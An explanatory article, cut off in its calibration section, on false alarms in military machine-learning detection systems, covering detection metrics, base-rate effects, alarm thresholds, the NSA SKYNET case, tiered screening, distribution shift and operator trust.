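# False alarms in military machine-learning systems and human trust in autonomous weapons and vehicles

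## What is a false alarm in a military detection system?

Armed forces use detection systems to find targets and threats such as vehicles in drone video, bombs buried under a road, explosives in air cargo and missiles on a radar screen. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when such a system reports a target, threat or obstacle that is not there, or labels a harmless object as one. The opposite error, called a miss or false negative, occurs when the system does not report a real target. Any system that works from imperfect data makes both errors, and its designers can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

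A target recognition system is software that finds and labels possible targets in sensor data. Some systems compare the data with stored templates of known vehicles. Others use machine learning, in which a model learns what a target looks like from labelled example images rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

### From image to alarm

Suppose a surveillance drone films a road with an infrared camera. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of a textbook on automatic target recognition, describes how software usually processes such images. The software receives each image along with data such as position, altitude, time of day and a terrain map. A prescreener first picks out patches that differ from their surroundings. A classifier then discards the patches that look like background and gives the rest a category and a score, such as "tank, 0.8". Much of the difficulty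 comes from clutter, which is anything that resembles a target but isn't one, such as a hot patch of ground or a gap between two trees.

The system raises an alarm only when a score exceeds the alarm threshold. An image patch that scores 0.8 appears on the operator's screen with a box around it if the threshold is 0.7, but not if it is 0.9. Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses and more false alarms. At the extreme, a system that declared a target at every pixel would never miss one. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which has one point for each threshold and dates from the radar work of the 1950s. A score of 0.8 does not mean that four in five such alarms are real, because the calculation behind it often assumes that all categories of target are equally common and that the training images resemble the new ones.

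The operator then looks at the boxed patch and decides whether it shows a target, sometimes using a poorer picture than the software had. In one example from the textbook, the software works on 14-bit images at 120 frames per second while the person watches 8-bit video at 30. If the operator accepts the alarm, it goes to a commander, who may order a second look, order a strike or take no action.

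Whether an alarm counts as false depends on the scoring rule. In a test, engineers compare the reported positions with a list of true ones, and they count an alarm as correct if it lies within a set distance of a real target or overlaps it. Under a strict rule, a report that falls between two parked tanks counts as a false alarm even though both tanks are real. Image analysts draw up the list of true positions, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes this list as expert opinion that will contain errors.

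### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

When the system examines an object, there are four possible outcomes. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) sets them out using an imaginary air cargo scanner that checks 10,100 items, 100 of which contain explosives.

| | System raises an alarm | System stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Real threat (100 items) | Hit: 90 | Miss: 10 |
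| No threat (10,000 items) | False alarm: 500 | Correct silence: 9,500 |

All the common performance measures come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Fraction | Cargo scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection (Pd), or recall | Share of real targets that the system flags | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 |
| Probability of false alarm (Pfa) | Share of non-targets that the system wrongly flags | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences) | 500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05 |
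| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | Share of alarms that turn out to be real | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 90 ÷ 590 = 0.15 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of silences that turn out to be right | correct silences ÷ (correct silences + misses) | 9,500 ÷ 9,510 = 0.999 |
| Prevalence, or base rate | Share of all examined objects that are real targets | (hits + misses) ÷ all objects | 100 ÷ 10,100 = 0.01 |
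| False alarm rate | Number of false alarms per hour, image or square kilometre | false alarms ÷ time, images or area | needs a time or an area |

This scanner looks good when judged by Pd and Pfa but bad when judged by PPV. Cazares attributes the first impression to developers, who ask how many of the threats the machine finds and how much harmless cargo it passes without an alarm. Cazares attributes the second to operators, who deal with the alarms all day. Of every 100 alarms, 85 are for harmless boxes, mainly because real threats are so rare in the cargo.

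An accuracy figure alone hides this. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, which for the scanner is 9,590 out of 10,100, or 95%. A scanner that never raised an alarm would miss all 100 threats but score 99%, because it would be right about the 10,000 harmless items. A scanner that found all 100 threats and raised 100 false alarms would also score 99%. Accuracy counts misses and false alarms as the same kind of mistake, and when targets are rare, correct decisions not to raise an alarm far outnumber both. Some tests of target recognition contain only targets. Engineers show the software tanks, trucks and armoured personnel carriers and count how often it picks the right label. The score gives no information about false alarms, because every item in the test is a target.

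To calculate Pfa, testers must count the times the detector correctly stayed silent. This is easy with separate crates but hard with a continuous road. Cazares describes a detector that drives ahead of a convoy looking for buried bombs. If it raises five false alarms over ten kilometres, its false alarm rate is one every two kilometres. But its Pfa depends on how the testers divide the road into sections. Ten-metre sections give a Pfa of about 0.005, while one-metre sections give about 0.0005 for the same five errors.

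The false alarm rate also depends on arbitrary choices. In video, one rock can set off 30 false alarms in a second, and the testers must decide whether to count these as one false alarm or 30. Very low rates are hard to verify. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, to confirm a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, analysts would have to establish what is on the ground across an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

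Readers of this literature should check which measure an author means. Many experiments use "false alarm rate" for Pfa, and Cazares found defence documents that use Pfa, PPV and false alarm rate interchangeably. For the cargo scanner, a reader could confuse 0.05 with 0.15, or either with a number of alarms per hour.

### Something, a tank, an enemy tank

An alarm can be partly right and partly wrong because it combines several claims. Detection means that something is there. Classification means that it is a certain kind of thing, such as a tank. Identification, in the sense that matters most to a commander, means that it is an enemy tank. Target recognition software often works from coarse labels to finer ones, and it may stop partway, for example at "tank" without the model. The meanings of these terms also vary between programmes. In one programme that dealt with people on foot, "identified"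 meant only that the system had distinguished a large weapon from a piece of lumber or a farm tool. At the gate of a base, it could mean recognising a particular person by their face.

Software can detect a tank and classify its type correctly but still raise a false alarm by reporting an ally's tank as an enemy's. The T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, serves in both NATO and hostile armies. A better camera may not help, because the difference between the two tanks is who operates them. Trucks raise a similar problem because the same vehicle comes in military and civilian versions. Test designers must decide whether an alarm on the civilian version counts as a hit, a false alarm or neither, so two honest testers can publish different figures for the same software.

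*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a fatal false alarm in central Iraq on 2 April 2003, when two US Navy F/A-18 jets flew towards an American Patriot air defence position. The Patriot system classified the lead jet as a ballistic missile and raised an alarm. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and because the system was in automatic engagement mode, it fired a few seconds later and killed the pilot. The alarm was a hit if judged as a detection, since there was an object in the sky, but it was false as a missile warning.

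### What an alarm sets off

The Patriot case also shows that the effect of a false alarm depends on how the system uses the detection. In aided target recognition, the software marks a patch of the image and a person examines it, so a false alarm takes a few seconds of attention. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions, which a person may accept or reject. A false alarm then reaches the person as a recommendation, and they must decide whether to act on it as well as what the patch shows.

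A false alarm in an autonomous vehicle triggers a manoeuvre. Konaev and colleagues describe the US Army's interest in supply convoys in which unmanned trucks follow a lead truck carrying soldiers. If an unmanned truck detects an obstacle that does not exist, it brakes or swerves before the soldiers know about the error.

In an autonomous weapon, a false alarm can trigger a shot. The Pentagon defines such a weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes weapons with a human supervisor who can override them. The supervisor has to intervene to stop a wrong shot, whereas a decision-support system leads to one only if the user approves it. The Department of Defense's *DoDD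 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous weapons, also covers semi-autonomous weapons and guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Commentators routinely confuse these categories, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

A military can move the same software from one of these roles to another. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. According to the revised text, humans initiate actions now, but future systems may have AI initiate them while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If that changes, a PPV that was once tolerable may become unacceptable. At a PPV of 0.15, an analyst who glances at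 each alarm loses some time, but a weapon that fired on each alarm would hit the wrong thing 85 times in 100.

### Trust and dependence

When a person decides how to respond to an alarm, the outcome depends on how that person interprets it. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Dependence is behaviour, the degree to which someone actually lets the system guide their actions. Lee and See call this behaviour reliance, but later researchers narrowed the word. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) divide dependence into compliance, which is acting on an alarm, and reliance, which is taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is there. A cargo screener complies by opening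 the crate that the scanner flagged, and relies by loading the other crates unopened.

Compliance and reliance need separate names because different errors should affect them. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain that compliance should depend on PPV, which false alarms lower, while reliance should depend on NPV, which misses lower. The stakes also matter, since a 15% chance that a crate holds a bomb is reason enough to open it.

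Researchers can observe compliance and reliance without asking people how they feel. Wiczorek and colleagues recorded how readily volunteers declared a threat when a cue signalled danger, when it signalled safety and when there was no cue. They measured compliance by how far danger cues shifted the answers from those given without a cue, and reliance by how far safety cues did. Dixon and colleagues had volunteers track a moving target with a joystick while an automated aid monitored a gauge. Poor tracking while the aid was silent suggested that a volunteer was checking the gauge rather than relying on the aid.

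Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires, but the answers are a weak guide to behaviour. Lee and See point out that workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or doubt it but follow it because 40 other alarms are waiting. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the experiments and found that, on average, people who reported more trust were not much more likely to depend on the automation. When experimenters made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence did. Soldiers saying in a survey that they trust a new system is therefore poor evidence of what they will do when it raises an alarm.

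The aim is to calibrate trust to how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, not simply to increase it. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's reliability "overtrust" and trust that falls short of it "distrust". Overtrust can lead to automation bias, which is following a system's wrong advice despite having grounds to see that it is wrong. Distrust can lead to algorithm aversion, which is rejecting advice that is right. A well-calibrated screener using the cargo scanner would doubt most alarms but trust the scanner nearly every time it stayed silent, and a single question about "trust in the scanner" cannot capture that combination.

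Calibration is also hard to establish. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate dependence but measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the advice. They add that calibration presupposes a known correct answer against which to judge the system. A laboratory can supply that answer, but staff in Cazares's cargo hall open only the crates that the scanner flags. They learn which alarms were false but not which crates the scanner missed, so the ten missed crates go onto the aircraft.

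## Why are most alarms false when real targets are rare?

When targets are rare, a detection system has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to find a target. Cazares's cargo scanner raises 90 true alarms and 500 false ones because harmless items outnumber threats by 100 to 1. Even if the scanner caught all 100 threats, it would still raise 500 false alarms, and its PPV would rise only from 15% to 17%.

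### Calculating PPV from Pd, Pfa and prevalence

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, gives the PPV at any prevalence. Suppose a system examines N objects and a share p of them are targets. The p × N targets set off Pd × p × N true alarms. The other (1 − p) × N objects set off Pfa × (1 − p) × N false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels N and gives:

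PPV = (Pd × p) ÷ (Pd × p + Pfa × (1 − p))

For the scanner, p is 100 ÷ 10,100, or about 0.0099. True alarms make up 0.0089 of all items and false alarms 0.0495, so the PPV is 0.0089 ÷ 0.0584, or 0.15.

The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds that an alarm is real = (Pd ÷ Pfa) × (p ÷ (1 − p))

The likelihood ratio, Pd ÷ Pfa, measures how many times more likely the system is to flag a target than a non-target. For the scanner, it is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. Before the scan, the odds that an item holds a bomb are 1 to 100. An alarm multiplies those odds by 18, giving 18 to 100, which is again a probability of 15%. The alarm is good evidence, since it makes a bomb 15 times as probable, but the probability was very low to begin with.

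If only one crate in 10,000 held a bomb, the same scanner would have a PPV of about 0.2%, and staff would open more than 550 crates for each bomb they found.

In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) rearranges the formula to calculate how large the likelihood ratio must be to reach a given PPV. The paper is about software that US courts use to predict which defendants will commit violence before trial, but the result holds for any yes-or-no classifier, including a person. At a prevalence of 1%, the ratio must be at least 99 for half of the alarms to be real. A scanner with a Pd of 0.90 would therefore need a Pfa of about 0.9%, less than a fifth of the Pfa of Cazares's scanner.

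| Prevalence | PPV if Pd is 0.90 and Pfa is 0.05 | Pd ÷ Pfa needed for half of alarms to be real | Highest Pfa that allows this at a Pd of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 9 | 10% |
| 1 in 20 | 49% | 19 | 4.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 99 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 999 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 9,999 | 0.009% |

Engineers cannot solve this problem by adjusting the scores. Suppose they learn that only 15% of the objects scored 0.8 are real targets, and they relabel that score as 0.15. The operator gets a more accurate probability, but the system still ranks the objects in the same order. Pollanen proves that any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the likelihood ratio at every threshold unchanged. To improve that ratio, engineers need a better sensor, a better model or more information about each object.

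A test can give a misleadingly high PPV. If half of the test items held bombs, Cazares's scanner would have a PPV of 95%. Cazares recommends this even split because it is cheaper than scanning thousands of harmless boxes. But testers should take only Pd and Pfa from such a test, and then calculate PPV using the prevalence they expect in the field. They can estimate that prevalence from past records or intelligence, and it will vary with time and place. A tip that led staff to a shipment where one item in ten held a bomb would raise the scanner's PPV to 67%.

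People often skip this calculation and assume that an alarm from an accurate machine is probably right. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on finding structural damage in images, calls this mistake the base rate fallacy and describes it in medicine and criminal justice too.

### Why designers choose low thresholds

Designers often choose a low threshold and accept the extra false alarms because a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. A bomb missed in a crate can destroy an aircraft, while a false alarm only wastes the time it takes to open the crate.

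Signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a noisy measurement contains a signal, gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Suppose an object's score implies a probability q that it is a target. Staying silent has an expected cost of q × (cost of a miss). Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm). The alarm is the cheaper choice when the odds q ÷ (1 − q) exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the prior odds p ÷ (1 − p) multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score. The rule is therefore to raise an alarm when

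likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio here is how many times more likely a target is than a non-target to produce one particular score, whereas Pd ÷ Pfa covers all scores above the threshold. The rule also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. *Performance Analysis of Ground Target Detection Utilizing Beidou Satellite Reflected Signals*, a paper on detecting objects from the navigation signals they reflect, gives a fuller version that includes those costs. It then sets the cost of a miss equal to that of a false alarm, a common choice in communications engineering that minimises the total number of errors.

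Treating a missed bomb and a false alarm as equally bad gives odd results when bombs are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, the scanner should then raise an alarm only when the score is at least 99 times as likely for a bomb as for harmless cargo. By this standard, as by accuracy, a scanner that never raises an alarm is better than Cazares's, because it would make only 100 errors, all missed bombs, while Cazares's makes 510.

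If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 99 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.1. The system should then raise an alarm even when a scan looks nearly ten times as typical of harmless cargo as of a bomb. Even if the scan gave no information, staff should open the crate, because a 1% chance of a bomb is well above the break-even point of 1 in 1,001.

A designer who properly weighs misses against false alarms may deliver a system in which nearly every alarm is false. If each false alarm among the 10,100 items counts as one penalty point and each miss as 1,000, Cazares's scanner receives 10,500 points, 500 for its false alarms and 10,000 for its ten misses. Opening every crate would result in slightly fewer points, 10,000, and would miss nothing. If a lower threshold raised Pd to 0.99 and Pfa to 0.30, the scanner would miss one bomb and raise 3,000 false alarms, for a total of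 4,000 points. This is by far the lowest total of the three options, and its PPV is 3%.

The right threshold also depends on how common bombs are where the system is used. If missed bombs and false alarms are given the same weights as before, but only one item in 10,000 is a bomb, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 10. A threshold set for a route with many bombs will therefore produce far too many alarms on a route with few.

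The rule assumes that every false alarm does the same amount of harm, but in practice the harm varies. Staff who have time to open 600 crates a day cannot open 3,099, and a real bomb may wait in the queue behind harmless boxes. Operators may also start to ignore the alarms, and then bombs can go unfound despite the high Pd. If an alarm leads to a shot rather than a search, a false alarm may kill someone, so the threshold should be much higher.

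### SKYNET: searching 55 million phones

The US National Security Agency (NSA) faced an extreme version of the problem when it searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Its slides, dated 5 June 2012, appear in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). The analysts had the phone identifiers of a few known couriers and looked for other phones that "behave similarly". They searched about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, using 80 features of how each phone travelled and made calls.

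To test the method, the analysts trained a model on six of seven known courier phones, then checked whether it could pick out the seventh. They compared the couriers with 100,000 random phones, which they assumed belonged to innocent people. With the threshold set so that the model missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. This figure is a Pfa, although it is labelled the false alarm rate in the slides. After the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", the Pfa fell to 0.008%.

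Even these small percentages produce many false alarms in a population of 55 million. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that 0.18% would be about 99,000 innocent people. At 0.008%, there would still be 4,400. The PPV depends on the number of couriers, which nobody outside al-Qaeda knew. If 1,000 of the phones belonged to couriers, the better model would find 500 of them, and about 10% of its alarms would be real. If there were 100 couriers, about 1% would be real. Half of the alarms would be real only if there were about 8,800 couriers in Pakistan.

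The error figures rest on little data. The miss rate was measured on seven phones, so it is very rough, and the false-alarm rate of 0.008% represents just eight phones out of 100,000. A 95% confidence interval around a count of eight runs from about 3 to 16, which corresponds to roughly 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms nationwide. The data scientist Patrick Ball objected to how the NSA trained the model and called its methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*.

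The model also ranked the phones, so the analysts did not have to act on every one above the threshold. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning the NSA had selected them for surveillance. A random 500 would have included fewer than one on average, so the ranking was much better than chance. But we can't calculate the PPV from these figures, because being under surveillance does not prove that someone is a courier, and the slides do not show who owned most of the other 479 phones.

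One slide names an owner. Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, whom the slide labels a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. Zaidan is a journalist who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. In a later lawsuit, Zaidan denied any association with al-Qaeda and said the job involved travelling to areas where militants were active and talking to people connected with them. If that is right, the alarm was false, and it probably arose because a reporter who visits militants moves around much as their couriers do.

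A national average hides this kind of clustering. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each. A system checks 100 indicators and flags anyone who matches at least three. Each indicator matches an innocent person 0.5% of the time in the first neighbourhood and 2% of the time in the second. The system flags about 1,400 people in the first and 32,300 in the second, so a fourfold difference in the match rate produces 23 times as many false alarms. Drivers, traders and reporters who worked in Pakistan's border regions may also have faced a much higher Pfa than the 0.008% measured on phones from the whole country.

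The published slides describe the results as preliminary and do not mention strikes, so they do not show whom, if anyone, the United States struck on the basis of this output. Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, suggested that many victims of US drone strikes may have been innocent people whom the system had flagged. Zaidan sued the US government, believing that the SKYNET result had put him on a list of people it intended to kill. The court found this too speculative, because a person listed in an intelligence database is not necessarily on such a list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018). Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that SKYNET chose targets alone, and more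 likely that analysts combined such tools with other intelligence.

### Screening in tiers

The main way to deal with rare targets is to combine sources in stages. A cheap system examines everything, and a slower or more expensive one examines only what the first one flags. A low positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are real, then matters less in the first system because its alarms only prompt a second check.

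In a 2015 version of the paper, Cazares sends the scanner's 590 flagged items to a second machine, which flags 88 of the 90 real threats and 25 of the 500 harmless items. The PPV of the final alarms is 88 ÷ 113, or 0.78. (The 2017 version has 20 false alarms instead of 25, which gives a PPV of 0.81.) Pd falls from 0.90 to 0.88 because the second machine misses two threats, and it cannot find the ten that the scanner missed.

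The second machine has the same Pfa as the scanner, 5% (25 ÷ 500), but a far better PPV, because 15% of the items that reach it are threats, compared with 1% of the original cargo. If it had to screen all 10,100 items alone with the same error rates, its PPV would be only 16%. When a machine flags an item, the odds that the item is a threat are multiplied by that machine's likelihood ratio. The odds start at 1 to 100, the scanner multiplies them by 18, and the second machine multiplies them by nearly 20, which brings them to about 3.5 to 1.

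Two stages may still not be enough. If one item in 10,000 is a bomb, the same two machines would have a PPV of only about 3%. A third stage as good as the second would raise the PPV to about 41%, but each extra stage can also discard real threats.

### When both stages make the same mistake

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the stages make their errors independently. The scanner's false alarms must be no more likely than other harmless items to set off the second machine. Cazares invented the second machine's error rates to illustrate the method, so we can't tell from the example whether real systems meet this condition.

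There is good reason to doubt that the two stages make errors independently, because the harmless items that reach the second stage are the ones that looked most like threats to the first. If a block of cheese has the same density as an explosive, a second machine that also measures density will flag it too. The table assumes that the second stage always wrongly flags a certain share of the scanner's 500 false alarms, plus 5% of the rest.

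| Share of the scanner's false alarms that always fool the second stage | False alarms remaining | Final PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 78% |
| 10% | 73 | 55% |
| 20% | 120 | 42% |
| 50% | 263 | 25% |
| 100% | 500 | 15% |

Even a 10% overlap nearly triples the number of false alarms. Shared errors do less harm to the probability of detection (Pd), because if both machines tend to miss the same well-hidden bombs, the second machine misses few of those the scanner found.

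The same difficulty affects any system that adds up many clues. Pollanen imagines a system that checks 1,000 indicators, each of which matches an innocent person 0.5% of the time. If the matches are independent, an innocent person has about a 3 in 10^35 chance of matching 15 particular indicators, but a system that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 would pick out about 226 people in a city of a million. Real indicators also overlap, because a person who visits one suspicious place will often pass through the places next to it. Pollanen roughly estimates that 10,000 location cells in a city may be equivalent to only about 64 independent ones, so 15 matches may be a few facts counted several times.

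When a person carries out the second stage, much depends on what evidence that person examines. An analyst checking a box that software has drawn on a drone image uses the same picture as the software, or a worse one, so both may mistake a rock for a vehicle in infrared. SKYNET was probably a mixed case. A second set of slides published by The Intercept shows courier models as one of several automated inputs to travel reports, which a person then reviews. The analysts checked whom a phone's owner met, which contacts the phones had in common and whether people shared handsets. Some of this was new evidence, because the courier search had deliberately avoided tracing calls from known suspects. But it all came from phone records, and a journalist who regularly met militants would look suspicious on most of these checks. The extra training data also came from the intelligence agencies' own reports.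 If the agencies had mistaken some kinds of traveller for couriers, the model could have learned the mistake and a reviewer could have confirmed it.

Physical inspection is a much better second stage. In Cazares's examples, trained staff examine flagged crates by hand, and remotely operated robots examine flagged spots on a road. Opening a crate provides information that the scanner did not. Analysts can rarely inspect a distant vehicle this way, but they can look for a different kind of evidence, such as radar to check an infrared image.

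Reviewers also know that the first stage has raised an alarm, which may make them too ready to agree with it or, after many false alarms, too ready to dismiss it. To find out how well a tiered system works, testers therefore have to give reviewers the first stage's actual alarms under working conditions. Reviewers who reject 95% of randomly chosen rocks and trucks may reject far fewer of those the software has already classified as tanks.

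## Why do models do worse in the field than in tests?

The calculations so far have treated Pd and Pfa as fixed, but both depend on the images the detector receives. Engineers measure them on a test set, and the figures hold in the field only if the new images resemble that set. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training or test data and the data it receives in use. The alarm threshold stays where the engineers set it, so a shift that raises the scores of rocks and trucks produces more false alarms, and one that lowers the scores of tanks produces more misses.

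### What a detector learns from labelled images

Most recent detectors are neural networks, which calculate scores from an image's pixels using millions of adjustable numbers. In training, the software scores a labelled image, compares the result with the label and changes each number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for thousands of images until the scores match nearly all the labels. The procedure doesn't specify which part of the image is the vehicle. If the tanks in the training images always stand on grass and the trucks on gravel, the network can get the labels right from the ground alone.

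*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how much networks rely on the background in radar images. On MSTAR, a public set of images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for more than 25 years, recent networks identify about 99% of the vehicles correctly. Shaya blanked out the centre of every training and test image, leaving only a strip of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge. A network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

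Clues like this fail when the scene changes. Shaya also used a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR, which shows 40 civilian vehicle models at several sites. A network trained on two simple scenes identified 96.8% of vehicles correctly in those scenes, but only 22.8% at factory, urban and woodland sites. When Shaya removed most of the background from all the images, the score at the new sites rose to 30.8%, which suggests that the background explains only a small part of the drop.

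A new viewing angle changes how a vehicle looks. A camera at ground level shows wheels and the profile of a gun, while one overhead shows a roof. In radar images, the shadow changes length and different parts of the vehicle reflect most strongly. Shaya trained networks at some radar angles and tested them at others, always with the same number of training images. Accuracy was between 71% and 89% at the training angles, but averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

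Changes in season, terrain and camouflage can also make a model do worse in the field. In infrared, a tank with a warm engine stands out against cold ground, but on a hot afternoon the rocks may be just as bright. Netting breaks up a vehicle's outline. Small, distant targets are especially hard to detect reliably. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *HyTBE* that a target of a few pixels has no stable shape or texture, so a detector depends on the target's contrast with its surroundings, which changes with every new background. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that two well-known detectors performed 30% and 50% worse on aerial photographs, where a person may cover only several pixels, than on ground-level ones.

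### The 2021 Air Force test

In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recognition program, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a second sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but put its own success rate at 90%. He blamed the training data.

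The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so this account doesn't show which change lowered the program's accuracy. Shaya's results make the angle a plausible cause. The account also omits the number of images, the definition of accuracy and the split between false alarms and misses. A program that raised three false alarms for every real missile it detected and one that missed three of every four missiles could both be "25% accurate", but they would cause very different problems for a commander. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One described only a test.

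Collecting better training data is harder for armed forces than for carmakers. Defense One noted that pedestrians are easier to photograph from many angles than Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. The military may also have plenty of overhead imagery but little from other angles. Officers and industry experts explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that much of the existing data is secret or stored in incompatible formats on separate systems.

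An enemy can also cause a shift on purpose. Camouflage lowers the scores a model gives to real targets, and decoys cause alarms on worthless ones. In simulations reported in *SAIPAS* (2025), added radar reflectors misled target recognition models about 71% of the time.

### How many more false alarms?

Many studies of shift, like Shaya's, test only on images of targets, so they don't measure false alarms. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) counted false alarms in *SULAND_v2*. They trained 35 versions of nine types of detector to find two kinds of small landmine in colour images of Italian grass and gravel, using inert or replica mines. They set each detector's threshold on Italian images, then tested the detector on other Italian images and on images from the United States. Three of the detectors show how differently the same shift can affect models.

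| Detector | PPV, Italy → US | Pd, Italy → US | False alarms per 100 images, Italy → US |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.92 → 0.46 | 0.85 → 0.40 | 2.1 → 41 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.81 → 0.68 | 1.7 → 7.8 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 0.91 → 0.98 | 0.76 → 0.36 | 2.1 → 0.7 |

The last column is calculated from the other two and the number of mines and images in each set. It is approximate because the study averages PPV and Pd over the two kinds of mine. The column also includes real mines that the detector mislabeled or boxed badly.

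YOLOv12-Small had the best overall score of the 35 detectors in Italy but came 15th on the American images, where it raised about 20 times as many false alarms per image and found fewer than half of the mines. D-FINE-XLarge raised fewer false alarms in the United States than in Italy but missed nearly two in three mines. RF-DETR-Large kept most of its PPV, partly because the American images had three times as many mines per image, but its false alarms per image more than quadrupled.

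Mistakes in the test can cause part of an apparent field gap. In the original version of this dataset, the labels for the two kinds of mine were swapped in the American images. Correcting that alone raised the average score of five YOLOv8 detectors on those images from 10 to 35 out of 100. The same detectors scored 69 on the Italian images, so a large gap remained.

Infrared detectors show a similar instability. Li and colleagues trained eleven detectors on two of three public datasets of small infrared targets and tested them on the third. DRPCANet had the lowest false-alarm rate of the eleven on one unseen dataset, wrongly flagging 7.9 pixels per million, but the highest on another, at 369 per million. In a 256-by-256-pixel image, those rates amount to about half a pixel and 24 pixels, and a real target may cover only a few. DRPCANet also detected fewer of the targets in the second dataset,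 85% instead of 94%.

A model can fail on images from a new sensor without its accuracy score making the failure obvious. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats in radar images with a resolution of about 20 metres, then tested them on images from another satellite with a resolution of about 1.5 metres. The best network's accuracy was 64.5%, exactly the share of cargo ships in the new images, because it labelled nearly every ship as cargo and recognised no tankers or fishing boats. If a network labelled nearly every truck as military in the same way, it would raise a false alarm for nearly every civilian truck.

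### Why a confident model can be wrong

A model's confidence score can differ from the probability that the model is right. The last step of a typical classifier, softmax, turns each category's raw score into a positive number and makes these numbers add up to 1. If the raw scores are 3 for "tank" and 1 for "truck", the confidence in "tank" is 0.88. Training raises the confidence in the correct label on the training images, but does not involve testing it on images from anywhere else.

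A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its outputs into groups by confidence. In each group they compare the average confidence with the share of correct outputs, and then they average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (outputs in group ÷ all outputs) × |share correct − average confidence|

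The figures below are invented. They describe a detector that raises 200 alarms on familiar ground and 200 on new ground.

| Average confidence | Alarms in each place | Share real, familiar ground | Gap | Share real, new ground | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Calibration error | | | 0.04 | | 0.51 |

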